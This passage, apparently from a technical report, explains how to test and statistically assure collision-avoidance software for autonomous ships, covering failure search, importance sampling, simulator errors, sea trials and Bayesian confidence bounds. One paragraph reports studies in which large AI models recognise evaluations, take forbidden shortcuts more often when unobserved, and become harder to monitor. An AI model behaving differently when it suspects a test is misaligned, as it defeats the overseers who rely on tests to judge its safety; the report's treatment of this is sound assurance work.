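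Sitorus and colleagues then changed the own ship's software so that it turned to port instead of starboard. The trained program, which had caused collisions in 68 layouts, now caused them in 19. The new software still had the weakness of responding to only one ship at a time. After ten million more steps of training on a mixture of both versions, the program caused collisions in 55 layouts with the port-turning software. If the 100 layouts were the same, the search before this retraining had missed a possible collision in at least 36 of them. A developer who stopped before the retraining would have concluded that the change made the ship much safer.

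### Generated encounters and training on failures

A search's results are easier to believe when it starts from realistic tracks. Sun and colleagues, who generate encounters from recordings in the Singapore Strait, trained their model on 1,094 northbound and 2,310 southbound tracks and produced 1,000 new tracks for each route. They took 192 from each set and paired every northbound track with every southbound one, shifting the timing by up to five minutes either way in 30-second steps, which gave 774,144 combinations. They kept those in which the ships came within 0.05 miles of each other and that also met limits on the predicted distance and time to the closest point of approach.

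Unlike the programs of Sitorus and colleagues, this procedure never runs a collision avoidance system, so it selects encounters that look dangerous on a chart, whether or not any software has trouble with them. The test window opens 100 seconds before the closest approach, when two ships meeting head-on at the median speeds are only about 0.4 miles apart. By the standards Salter describes, that is too late for an early manoeuvre, so a tester who wants to judge early action has to open the window sooner. The tracks would then give a search a realistic place to begin.

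Developers can also search for failures while training the software. Müller and colleagues trained a navigation program by reinforcement learning in open-sea encounters with one target ship. In each round, an optimiser generated 16 new scenarios by adjusting the target ship's movements. It had up to 320 attempts per scenario to make the own ship break a give-way rule. If the rule did not yet apply, the optimiser first tried to create an encounter in which it did. The training then drew on the 1,024 most recent scenarios.

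The target ship had to obey the rules so that any violation was the own ship's fault. The researchers used only one target ship because, with more, the optimiser could easily create situations where the own ship had to break one rule to obey another. These restrictions make the failures easier to interpret than collisions caused by two ships steering at the own ship, but they also exclude the rule-breaking ships that the own ship will meet at sea.

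They compared the result with a program trained only on random encounters, using 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 that the optimisers had found. The table gives the share of runs in which the own ship complied with the give-way rule, among those where the rule applied:

| Training | Random encounters | Encounters found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters only | 78.3% | 35.9% |
| Search-generated encounters | 89.2% to 90.0% | 71.7% to 73.3% |

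Counting runs in which no rule applied as passes raises the pass rate of the program trained on random encounters to 95.7% on random encounters. On the encounters found by search, the same measure gives 57.6%. A developer who tested only on random encounters could have reported 95.7% without discovering the lower rate.

Training on failures improved compliance in both columns. The right-hand column overstates the improvement because its test encounters came from the pools used to train the search-trained programs, but the left-hand column does not have this problem. The search-trained programs also reached their destination less often on random encounters, in 44% to 47% of runs compared with 75.1% for the other program. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal, visible in the larger avoiding turns that the search-trained program made.

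### Importance sampling

A tester can concentrate on dangerous encounters and still calculate a rate, provided the tester knows how much more often they occur in the test than in service. This is importance sampling. The tester draws scenarios from a test distribution q instead of the operational profile p, and gives each run a weight of p(x) / q(x) to correct for the difference:

estimated collision rate = (sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a collision) / (number of runs)

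Prototype C collides with one in 200 of the rule-breaking ships that make up 2% of its encounters, or once in 10,000 encounters overall. In 10,000 runs drawn at random, the tester should expect one collision on average, but could easily see none or three.

Suppose the tester puts a rule-breaking ship in half of the runs instead. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. About 25 of the 5,000 runs with a rule-breaking ship end in a collision, so the estimate is

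25 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is correct. The standard error is about 20% of the estimate. Random sampling would need 250,000 runs to be as precise.

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020), a paper on driverless cars, cites research that uses importance sampling in this way to estimate a failure probability with little random error. The gain in precision depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Only 5,000 runs have rule-abiding ships, compared with 9,800 under random sampling, and each carries a large weight. A single collision among them would nearly triple the estimate. If there are none, the rule of three puts the upper confidence bound on their contribution to the failure probability at 0.98 × 3 / 5,000, or 5.9 in 10,000, which is almost six times the estimate.

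A tester who is sure that rule-abiding ships pose no danger might leave them out and put a rule-breaking ship in all 10,000 runs. About 50 runs end in a collision, each with a weight of 0.02, so the estimate is again one in 10,000, and the standard error falls to 14%. But suppose C also has an undiscovered fault that makes it collide with one in 1,000 rule-abiding ships. Its true rate is then 10.8 in 10,000, but the test still gives an estimate of 1.0 in 10,000 with the same standard error. The standard error measures only the variation among the scenarios in the test, so it can't reveal failures in scenarios the tester left out.

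The weights also carry over any error in the operational profile. If rule-breaking ships make up 6% of real traffic instead of the assumed 2%, the collision rate is three times the estimate, however many runs the tester adds. Sitorus and colleagues' waypoints and Müller and colleagues' optimised movements have no such weights, because they did not come from a known distribution and nobody knows how often real ships move like that, so their results can't be converted into a rate.

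### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the developer searches for failures in the prototype, and none of the 50,000 runs ends in a collision. The rule of three does not apply here, because the search chose each run based on the results of earlier runs. The developer therefore cannot use it to claim a bound of 0.006%.

If the search picked encounters that were harder for this particular software than those in ordinary traffic, the developer could conclude that the true rate is lower still. But searches usually look for encounters with little room or time to spare, and B's fault has nothing to do with either. A learning program could steer target ships at B skilfully for 50,000 runs and rarely use a speed between 11.3 and 11.6 knots.

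The value of a search that finds no failures depends on how likely it was to find a fault if there was one. To measure this, the tester makes copies of the software, plants a different defect in each, and runs the same search with the same number of runs on every copy. Suitable defects include a range of speeds in which the software loses track of ships, a failure to detect vessels astern, a turn that starts two minutes late, and faults that developers repaired in earlier versions. The search's detection rate, s, is the share of copies in which it finds a failure.

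Let f be the probability, before the search, that the prototype has a fault of the kinds planted. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

f(1 − s) / (f(1 − s) + 1 − f)

If f is 50% and the search caught 18 of 20 planted faults, finding none in the prototype lowers the probability that it has such a fault from 50% to 9%. If the search caught only 4 of 20, the probability falls only to 44%. Twenty copies are also a small sample. With 18 of 20 caught, the true detection rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence, which would leave a probability of 22%.

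The calculation covers only faults that resemble the planted ones, and a tester can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. It also does not give a collision rate, because a 9% chance that some fault remains is compatible with a fault that causes a collision once a century or once a month. The developer can report that a search with a known detection rate found no failure within stated ranges. That is useful evidence, but it does not put a bound on the collision rate.

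The detection rate also applies only to one search and one version of the software. Sitorus and colleagues' program lost most of its power when the own ship began to turn to port, and recovered most of it only after retraining. A developer who updates the prototype and repeats the same search should therefore expect to find fewer failures whether or not the update helped. Training the software on the failures a search finds creates a similar problem, because the software becomes good at handling exactly what that search looks for. A different search, preferably run by people who did not train the software, is a better test for remaining failures.

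## From the simulator to the sea

Random sampling and falsification both test a simulated ship. If the simulator is wrong about something that matters, more runs don't help, because they all contain the same error. In a typical simulation, the software receives positions from modelled sensors, steers a modelled hull, runs on an office computer and meets target ships controlled by a few lines of code instead of a crew. Whether an error in any of these would turn a pass into a failure depends on the margin by which the run passed.

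In the crossing used earlier, both ships make 10 knots and the target ship comes from starboard. If the own ship turns 60 degrees with five minutes left, it passes at 0.59 miles, which meets a half-mile limit with 165 metres to spare. Until the turn, the ships approach each other at 7.3 metres per second, and each second of delay reduces the passing distance by 3.6 metres. The run therefore fails if the turn is 46 seconds late, whether because of a late radar detection, a slow computer or a heavy hull.

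### Sensors

At sea, the software has to estimate the positions, courses and speeds that many simulators supply exactly, and small errors in position become large errors in speed. Suppose each radar position has a typical error of 8 metres and the radar measures every three seconds. The speed calculated from two successive positions then has a typical error of 8 × √2 / 3 = 3.8 metres per second, or about 7 knots. A tracking program averages many positions to reduce this error, but the more it averages, the later it detects that a target ship has turned. Poor sensing would show up as late manoeuvres, closer passes and repeated changes to the chosen manoeuvre.

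Løvoll and colleagues ran a model ferry, steered by a simplified version of a published collision avoidance algorithm, through two simulated encounters, a crossing and a head-on meeting. They added random errors to the target ship's true position and measured the effect by increasing the standard deviation of the errors in steps, running each encounter 1,000 times at every step.

| | Crossing | Head-on |
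|---|---|---|
| Closest distance with exact positions | 358 m | 374 m |
| Average closest distance with large errors | about 330 m, from 8 m of error | about 365 m, above 15 m of error |
| Course changes of more than 10° with exact positions | about 7 | about 3 |

As the errors grew, the closest distances also varied more from run to run, and the ship changed course more often. A loss of 28 metres is small, but it can change a test result. With a limit of 350 metres, the crossing with exact positions passes every time, while the average run with large errors fails.

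Seven course changes in one crossing is a poor result under Rule 8 even with exact positions. Løvoll and colleagues suspect a weakness in the algorithm they chose. They simulated only calm, open water and did not base the errors on measurements from real sensors, so another ship could lose much more or much less than 28 metres.

Their method is more widely useful than their figures. A tester can choose the smallest acceptable passing distance, find the largest sensor error at which the software still achieves it, and require sensors with smaller errors. To check the real sensors, the tester can sail past a boat that logs its own position precisely and compare that log with the sensor readings. Random scatter is a mild kind of error. A radar may also lose a small boat among wave echoes for a minute or merge two ships into one, and the tester has to simulate such faults separately.

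### The hull, wind and waves

The figure of 0.59 miles assumes that the own ship turns instantly. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) simulate a 175-metre container ship that turns at up to 1.7 degrees per second and a 305-metre tanker that turns at up to 0.45. At those rates, a 60-degree turn takes the container ship 35 seconds and the tanker 134 seconds. If both make the turn at a steady 10 knots, the container ship passes the target ship at 0.55 miles and the tanker at 0.43. The tanker therefore fails a test it would pass in a simulator with instant turns. These figures still ignore sideways drift, wind and waves.

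Testers can measure such errors by running the same software on a simulated ship and a physical one. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (Gezer, Moreau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison at NTNU, a Norwegian university, using a one-metre model ship in a 32-metre basin. The software had to bring the ship to the four corners of a three-metre square, with a different heading at each. There were no waves and no other ships.

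| Typical error | Simulator | Basin |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 cm | 18 cm |
| Heading | 0.4° | 4.3° |
| Speed | 3.1 cm/s | 3.6 cm/s |

The model ship completed the task, but its heading error was ten times as large as in the simulator. Gezer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to thruster behaviour and outside disturbances, which the simulator did not model. They also moored a model drillship in 44 wave conditions and compared the measured forces with those from a more detailed simulator. This simulator overestimated the forces, partly because its hull data described a longer and heavier version of the ship, but its predictions rose and fell with the measured forces across wave conditions.

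Basin tests introduce their own errors. For the waves to behave correctly, the model's speed must shrink with the square root of its length. A 1:32 model therefore sails 5.7 times slower than the full-size ship but completes its manoeuvres 5.7 times faster. A one-second delay in the model's computer thus corresponds to 5.7 seconds on the real ship. Water friction does not scale in the same way, so the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with friction, is about 180 times too low. This distorts the drag and the propellers' thrust. Gezer and colleagues conclude that such tests can confirm that an algorithm works as intended, but that its settings need retuning for a larger vessel. They plan to move next to a half-scale ferry and a full-size research ship.

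### Computers and delays

If the software takes ten seconds to plan a manoeuvre, a pure simulation can stop its clock until the plan is ready. At sea, the ships in the example would come 73 metres closer in that time, and the passing distance would shrink by 36 metres.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing removes the pause by connecting the ship's actual control computer to a simulator that runs in real time. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Tornese and colleagues that tested a collision avoidance system this way. The useful measurement is the time from a sensor message to the rudder order, in both busy traffic and simple encounters. The worst delay matters more than the average, because a ten-second delay rarely decides a test, but a computer that freezes and takes a minute to restart would use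 up the whole margin in the example.

### The behaviour of other crews

Position errors and delays have physical causes that a tester can measure. It is harder to model what the officers on other ships will do. Testers commonly choose among four kinds of target ship:

| Target ship | What it tests well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a fixed course | Whether the own ship can avoid a collision alone | Never responds to the own ship |
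| Repeats a recorded track | Response to realistic movements | Responds to a ship that is no longer there |
| Follows the rules and reacts | Ordinary encounters in which both ships act | May correct the own ship's mistakes |
| Breaks the rules | Late action under Rule 17 | The tester must decide how, and how often, it breaks them |

A target ship on a fixed course can also belong in the last row. Keeping its course is correct if it is the stand-on vessel but breaks the rules if it should give way. A report that mentions only "non-reacting target ships" therefore leaves out whether the own ship had to deal with rule-breakers.

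Krasowski and colleagues built their sailing model to provide target ships that react. Its first layer checks every second whether a collision is possible and which rule applies, then sets waypoints for the manoeuvre. In a crossing where it must give way, the ship turns at least 45 degrees to starboard, passes behind the other ship, and resumes its route once the other ship is far enough behind. As the stand-on vessel, it keeps its course and speed. The second layer calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow the waypoints. Because the layers are separate, a tester can change the type of ship without rewriting the rules.

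They tested the model in 4,049 critical scenarios, each with two ships. In 2,000 of them, both ships used the model. Another 2,000 had the same kind of layout, but the other ship followed a fixed path and never reacted. The last 49 came from AIS recordings off the United States in January 2019. The researchers ran every set once with the container ship and once with the tanker:

| Scenarios | Collisions, container ship | Collisions, tanker | Followed all tested rules, container ship and tanker |
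|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with two reacting ships | 0% | 0% | 94.9% and 83.4% |
| 2,000 with one non-reacting ship | 2.8% | 4.1% | 95.4% and 91.3% |
| 49 from AIS recordings | 0% | 0% | 100% and 100% |

The same software had either no collisions or between 56 and 82, depending on how the other ship behaved. In every collision, the ship that used the model was the stand-on vessel. It kept its course as the rules require, and the other ship failed to give way. The model had no emergency manoeuvre for that case because Krasowski and colleagues had left one out as unnecessary when everyone follows the rules. A developer who tested only with rule-following target ships would not have noticed the omission.

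The 49 collision-free runs from AIS recordings are weaker evidence than they look, because a ship that collides in 2.8% of encounters has a 25% chance of getting through 49 without a collision. The tanker's low rule score also depends partly on the pass mark, since allowing it 15 more seconds to manoeuvre raises the score from 83.4% to 92%.

The study shows that the model mostly follows the rules, but it does not measure how closely the model resembles human officers. A tester could check this by running the model from the same starting positions as the give-way ships in recorded crossings, then comparing when they turned, how far they turned and how closely they passed. Real crews would probably differ more from one another than copies of one program do, so a test set could contain several kinds of crew, in proportions estimated from the recordings. The tester could also add extra rule-breakers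 and correct for their increased share afterwards.

Simulating ships that react also makes testing slower. The researchers' program needed about 0.07 seconds of computing per simulated second for one ship and 0.34 for six. At those rates, a half-hour encounter between two ships takes about three and a half minutes to simulate, and 30,000 of them would take about 75 days on one computer. The researchers expect that faster code would reduce the time considerably.

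### Repeating the encounters with real ships

The most direct check is to run the simulator's scenarios again at sea. MARIN organised such a trial in March 2019 with the SeaZip 3, a 26-metre crew supply vessel that used navigation software from Robosys, the company behind the 2026 campaign at MARIN. According to MarineLink's *Marine Autonomy Put to the Test*, published in May 2019, the software first passed 11 potential collision scenarios in MARIN's ship simulator. Two months later, the SeaZip 3 was to repeat them over two days in the North Sea with two real target ships, 30 and 66 metres long. The encounters included head-on meetings, crossings, overtaking and a ship that failed to give way, and in some of them the second target ship crowded the area.

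According to the article, which a manager at Robosys wrote, the SeaZip 3 reacted safely at all times, although more time would have allowed better tuning. The article gives no passing distances. The trial is good evidence that the software could control a real vessel among real ships, but weak evidence that the simulator was accurate, because a run can be safe both in the simulator and at sea while the passing distances differ by hundreds of metres. Even if the 11 encounters had been a random sample and the simulated and real verdicts had agreed every time, the simulator could give the wrong verdict in up to 24% of encounters, at 95% confidence.

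Trials with real ships also have to keep the ships safe, so the crew will step in before a close encounter becomes dangerous. Mixed tests avoid this problem by having a real vessel on the water encounter a simulated ship. The simulator sends the simulated ship's radar track and AIS messages to the real vessel's software, and it receives the real vessel's position so that the simulated ship can react.

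In *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel describe tests of this kind that the German Aerospace Center published in December 2025. They installed a market-ready steering system with a collision avoidance function on a test boat and set up a head-on meeting with a simulated ship. The boat's data took 273 milliseconds on average to reach the simulator. At the closing speed in the crossing example, the ships would get only two metres closer in that time.

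Piotrowski and colleagues concluded that the system did not meet the COLREG. When the simulated ship held its route, the boat began to avoid it, tried to return to its own route too early, detected the danger again and turned a complete circle. When the simulated ship turned to starboard as the rules require, the boat hesitated between avoiding the ship and returning to its route, and made two full circles. The paper gives turning rates of up to about 350 degrees per second, which is implausible for any boat and suggests an error in the units or the heading data. Even without those figures, the circles would fail the system on clear and consistent manoeuvring.

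The problem was thus more severe with a reacting target ship than with a passive one. The boat and the simulated ship kept responding to each other, which can't happen when the target follows a fixed path. The tests covered only one basic encounter, and since the simulator supplied finished radar tracks, they did not test whether the boat could detect a ship. Mixed tests cover the hull, the weather and the onboard computers well, but the sensors need separate trials.

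### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A few paired trials, in which the tester runs the same scenario in the simulator and at sea, can also supply a numerical correction. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed such a method for robot arms. It needs a score between 0 and 1 for every run. With n paired scenarios and N further simulated ones, the estimate of the average score in reality is:

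(average of the N simulated scores) + (average of real score − simulated score over the n pairs)

The second term estimates the simulator's error. Suppose a tester scores each run for safe passing distance, with 1 as the best score, and repeats five scenarios at sea:

| Scenario | Simulator | Sea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
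| 4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.71 | −0.09 |

A further 1,000 simulated runs average 0.84, so the corrected estimate is 0.84 − 0.09 = 0.75. This is higher than the 0.71 average at sea because the five chosen scenarios happened to be harder than usual.

The tester then allows for uncertainty in both the simulator's error and the simulated average. Badithela and colleagues calculate an interval for each and add the two. They suggest giving about nine-tenths of the permitted 5% risk to the interval for the simulator's error, because it depends on so few trials. If the differences follow a normal distribution and the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the result is 0.75 ± 0.07. The five sea trials alone would give 0.71 ± 0.19.

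The example is easier than real cases because its simulator is wrong by almost the same amount every time, which makes the error easy to estimate. For robot arms, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by 20% to 25%, but Badithela and colleagues also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. Their own intervals do not assume a normal distribution and would be much wider with only five pairs.

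The tester also has to pick the paired scenarios at random from the same source as the others. If the tester repeats only the encounters that are easy to stage, the correction will miss the errors in the difficult ones. Sea trials are expensive, so it would help to stop as soon as the result is precise enough. But ordinary confidence intervals lose their stated confidence if the tester checks them after each trial. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine real and simulated runs so that the interval stays valid whenever the tester stops. So far they have demonstrated the method on synthetic examples.

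Neither method helps a developer much when there are no failures. Suppose a tester runs 2,000 random encounters in simulation and repeats a random 20 of them at sea, all without a failure. Any failure at sea is either one the simulator would have predicted or one it would have missed. The simulated runs bound the rate of predicted failures at 0.26% of encounters with 99.5% confidence, but the 20 pairs bound the rate of missed failures only at 14.4% with 95.5% confidence. The combined bound is 14.6% at 95% confidence, slightly worse than the 13.9% from the 20 sea trials alone. More simulated runs would reduce only the 0.26%. To show statistically that the simulator misses fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters, the tester would need about 31,000 failure-free pairs.

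A tester can learn more from a few sea trials about passing distances, because every trial yields a measurement. Suppose a tester runs 59 random paired trials, and the real passing distance falls short of the simulated one by at most 120 metres. The tester can then be 95% confident that the shortfall is no more than 120 metres in at least 95% of encounters, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The tester can add 120 metres to the half-mile limit and rescore all the simulated runs. The crossing with 165 metres to spare would still pass. With 11 trials, as on the SeaZip 3, the largest shortfall would cover only 76% of encounters at the same confidence. Even with 59, up to one encounter in 20 could have a larger error, so the developer still needs physical reasons to trust the simulator in rare cases.

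### Software that behaves differently in service

Paired trials correct for errors in the simulator, but they rely on the software behaving the same way after the tests end. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that a system that learns during operation may drift from the behaviour the testers approved. They also note that the current European rules for marine equipment do not explicitly require new software tests after an update.

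Large AI models add a further difficulty, because they may recognise a test. In *Navigation-GPT* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used large language models to advise a ship's captain on avoiding collisions, and evaluated them in simulation. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six general-purpose models. Their written reasoning said they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of cases in a safety test, compared with 5% to 24% in real use. Suspecting a test does not always change what a model does, and the change can go either way. In a tentative experiment, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) found that one model took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs when told that the environment measured its behaviour, compared with 34% otherwise. But the six models in the OpenAI study did worse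 in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Watching a model in service may not reveal such a change either, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Nobody has shown that a ship's navigation model behaves like this, but unnaturally exact positions or inconsistent sensor data could reveal a simulator to such a model. If a large AI model steers a vessel, its passes in simulation support a claim about service only if the developer also compares its behaviour there with logs from ordinary voyages, in encounters as similar as possible.

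## Adding other evidence to the test results

A developer needs about 30,000 random collision-free encounters to show, by the zero-failure calculation, that a vessel collides less than once in 10,000 encounters. Systems can be approved without enough testing to show statistically that they are safe. Airlines, for example, fly every day with software that, on Butler and Finelli's figures, nobody could have tested for long enough.

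The objection is correct about tests on their own, but authorities seldom rely on them alone. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, note that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of high-quality development practice in place of statistical proof, while Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good engineering and independent checks. Either way, the assessor knows something about the system before counting any failure-free encounters, and still has to work out how many such encounters that knowledge is equivalent to.

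### A confidence stated before the tests

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible collision rate, and updates it with the test results. Nobody has the evidence to specify a prior in such detail. If the assessor fills the gaps with a convenient curve, the choice of curve may determine the result, especially when the tests contain no failures.

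*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior distribution. Before testing, the assessor states a confidence θ that the collision probability per encounter is at most some small value ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that leaves the least confidence after the tests.

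Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved which prior that is. For clean tests it contains only two collision rates. One is ε itself, with probability θ. The other lies just above p, the limit that the tester wants to demonstrate, with probability 1 − θ. A vessel far above the limit would soon collide in the tests, so the hardest one to expose is a vessel that barely exceeds it. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

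θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

for any p greater than ε. The theorem also allows for failures and for a lowest achievable rate, but both drop out of the formula when every encounter is clean.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the prototype collides at most once in 100,000 encounters, and the limit is one in 10,000. Imagine 10,000 vessels that fit the least favourable prior, and count how many are still without a collision after each test series:

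| Clean encounters | Vessels at 1 in 100,000 | Vessels just above 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 55 | 8,995 | 995 | 90.04% |
| 8,300 | 8,283 | 436 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 6,667 | 50 | 99.3% |

With prior evidence, about 8,300 failure-free encounters are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 30,000 without it. Fifty-five failure-free encounters raise the confidence by 0.04 percentage points. That figure assumes the encounters are random, and DNV's 55 situations are not.

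Unlike the 95% of the zero-failure bound, this 95% is the probability that the vessel itself meets the limit, given what the assessor believed beforehand. The saving is therefore only as sound as θ:

| Confidence θ before testing | Clean encounters needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |
| 95% | 0 |

If θ is below about 56%, the assessor needs more than the 30,000 encounters in the ordinary calculation. At 95%, the assessor needs no tests, because they already have the confidence that the tests were meant to establish. The value of ε matters less. If the assessor were 90% confident that the vessel was perfect (ε = 0), the number of encounters needed would fall only from 8,300 to 7,500. But no number of failure-free encounters can support a limit below ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe in a lower failure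 rate.

### The same calculation for driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to cars, using the American road death rate as the limit. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the number rises to 476 million.

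A single failure can cancel the advantage. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with θ = 90% needs 3.88 billion miles. With a prior that makes all rates equally likely, the assessor would need 1.15 billion. The first figure is higher because the death changes the least favourable prior. Under the new prior, good cars are almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence of a bad car.

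The same thing happens with the ship if we assume that no vessel can do better than one collision in a million encounters. If the series includes one collision, the assessor needs about 54,000 encounters in all, more than the 47,400 that the ordinary calculation requires for a plan that allows one collision.

### How much the remaining doubt matters

A confidence of 90% leaves a 10% probability that the collision rate is higher than ε, with no limit on how much higher. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system that has a 90% probability of having a failure rate of one in ten million missions and a 10% probability of having a rate of one in a hundred. Its average failure rate is about one in 1,000 missions, and nearly all of that comes from the 10% probability of the higher rate.

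Before any testing, the ship's worst-case average collision rate is one in ten encounters, because the doubtful 10% might be vessels that always collide. After 55 random failure-free encounters it falls to about one in 1,400, and after 8,300 to about one in 68,000. A short random series is therefore useful because it rules out the most dangerous vessels, although it barely changes the confidence in a limit of one in 10,000.

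Calculating this average requires finding the least favourable prior again. Reusing the prior from the earlier table would give an average of 1.9 collisions in 100,000 encounters after 55 clean ones, which is nearly 40 times too low. Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake, because a prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another.

They suggest basing θ on the share of earlier systems, built and checked in the same way, that turned out to meet the goal. To be 95% sure that at least 90% of such systems meet the goal, an assessor would need 29 comparable systems that all did, and autonomous ships have few predecessors. Past failures are another reason for caution. Bishop and colleagues recall that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain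 to destroy the rocket. Both had gone through expensive development and verification. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

As a partial remedy, Strigini proposes a backup claim that would still hold if the main one were wrong. If the assessor can also show that, even then, the prototype would collide at most once in 1,000 encounters, the worst-case average probability of a collision per encounter before any testing drops from one in ten to about one in 9,000.

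### When the tests depend on one another

The formula assumes that each encounter is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens when the assessor is not sure of that. In its model, one failure can make the next more likely, and the assessor uses a second number, φ, for the probability that the results depend on each other in this way.

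In the worst case, the runs all pass or fail together. A vessel just above the limit then almost certainly passes the whole series, however long it is. This could happen if the program that generates encounters never produces the difficult kind, or if the scoring program misses failures. The confidence becomes

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)]

The last term does not shrink as n grows. With the earlier values and a doubt φ of only 1%, the confidence rises and then falls:

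| Clean encounters | Confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 8,300 | 94.4% |
| 45,000 | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | 97.1% |
| 300,000 | 81.8% |
| 500,000 | 37.8% |

Confidence in a vessel's safety can fall as failure-free encounters accumulate. A vessel that collides once in 100,000 encounters should have had about five collisions in 500,000, so a record with none suggests a fault in the test more than a safe ship. In an example from Salako and Zhao with 100,000 failure-free runs, the 99% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per run is 4.7 in 100,000 if the runs are independent. With a 0.35% doubt about independence, the bound rises to one in ten.

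If the system might have no faults, so that ε is zero, the confidence levels off instead of falling. With θ = 90% and φ = 5%, it cannot exceed 94.7%.

A few failures during the tests can help by showing that the runs do not all pass or fail together. A tester can get some of the same reassurance by checking that the test series exposes planted faults.

The log should also record how the software failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. It shows that if the records count failures without distinguishing these two types, even an analysis meant to be conservative can produce a dangerously optimistic result.

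### Past safe operation as grounds for a little more

A port authority may not need a collision rate at all. It may only want to know whether the vessel will get through the next few months without an accident. Bishop and colleagues answer that question directly. The assessor states a probability P that the system has no fault that could cause an accident, and assumes the worst about the remaining 1 − P. Let y be the chance that a faulty vessel would have got through the past period without an accident. The probability of getting through a further period k times as long is then at least the smallest value, over all y between 0 and 1, of

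[P + (1 − P)yᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)y]

Only the ratio of the two periods matters, so the unit can be encounters, voyages or months of steady service. Suppose a ferry has completed 12 months without an accident, and the authority wants 95% confidence in the next period:

| Probability P of no fault | Further period at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7% | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 10 weeks |
| 82% | 1 year |
| 90% | 3 years |
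| 93% | 10 years |

The long periods depend almost entirely on P. The short ones are more useful, since even a sceptical assessor can support a few more weeks and then repeat the calculation with a longer record. If a yard keeps adding ships at a constant rate, the fleet uses up the allowance faster. In that case k becomes √(k + 1) − 1, so three years for a fixed fleet becomes one year.

An assessor can plausibly assign a probability to a system having no faults only if the system is simple. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest using the probability that the accident rate is below a very small bound, which limits how far ahead the assessor can forecast safe operation. If the ferry makes 40 crossings a day and the bound is one accident in 100,000 crossings, an accident rate equal to the bound would give a 5% chance of an accident within about 128 days. No record of past crossings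 could justify 95% confidence in a longer accident-free period without evidence for a lower bound.

The method also requires the ship, the route and the traffic to stay the same, and a single accident removes all the confidence gained. Bishop and colleagues consider it best suited to vehicles that do well-understood tasks in controlled places such as mines and factories. A ferry on a fixed crossing comes fairly close to that, but a cargo ship that sails anywhere does not. Their "no fault" claim also does not cover accidents caused by other people's reckless driving, so the ferry's assessor would still have to estimate separately how often another vessel might run into it.

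### What can stand behind the prior

An assurance case is a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it is the natural place to justify θ. For an autonomous passenger ferry, Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, describe a framework from DNV that uses three kinds of evidence:

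- Observations of how a component behaves, from simulations, trials or service.
- Insight into how the component works inside.
- Circumstantial evidence about the developer, such as its knowledge and ability to succeed.

The formula already counts random test encounters in n, so an assessor who also used them to raise θ would count them twice. Most of the support for θ therefore has to come from insight and the developer's record. Observations not counted in n can also contribute, such as the results of a failure search with a known detection rate.

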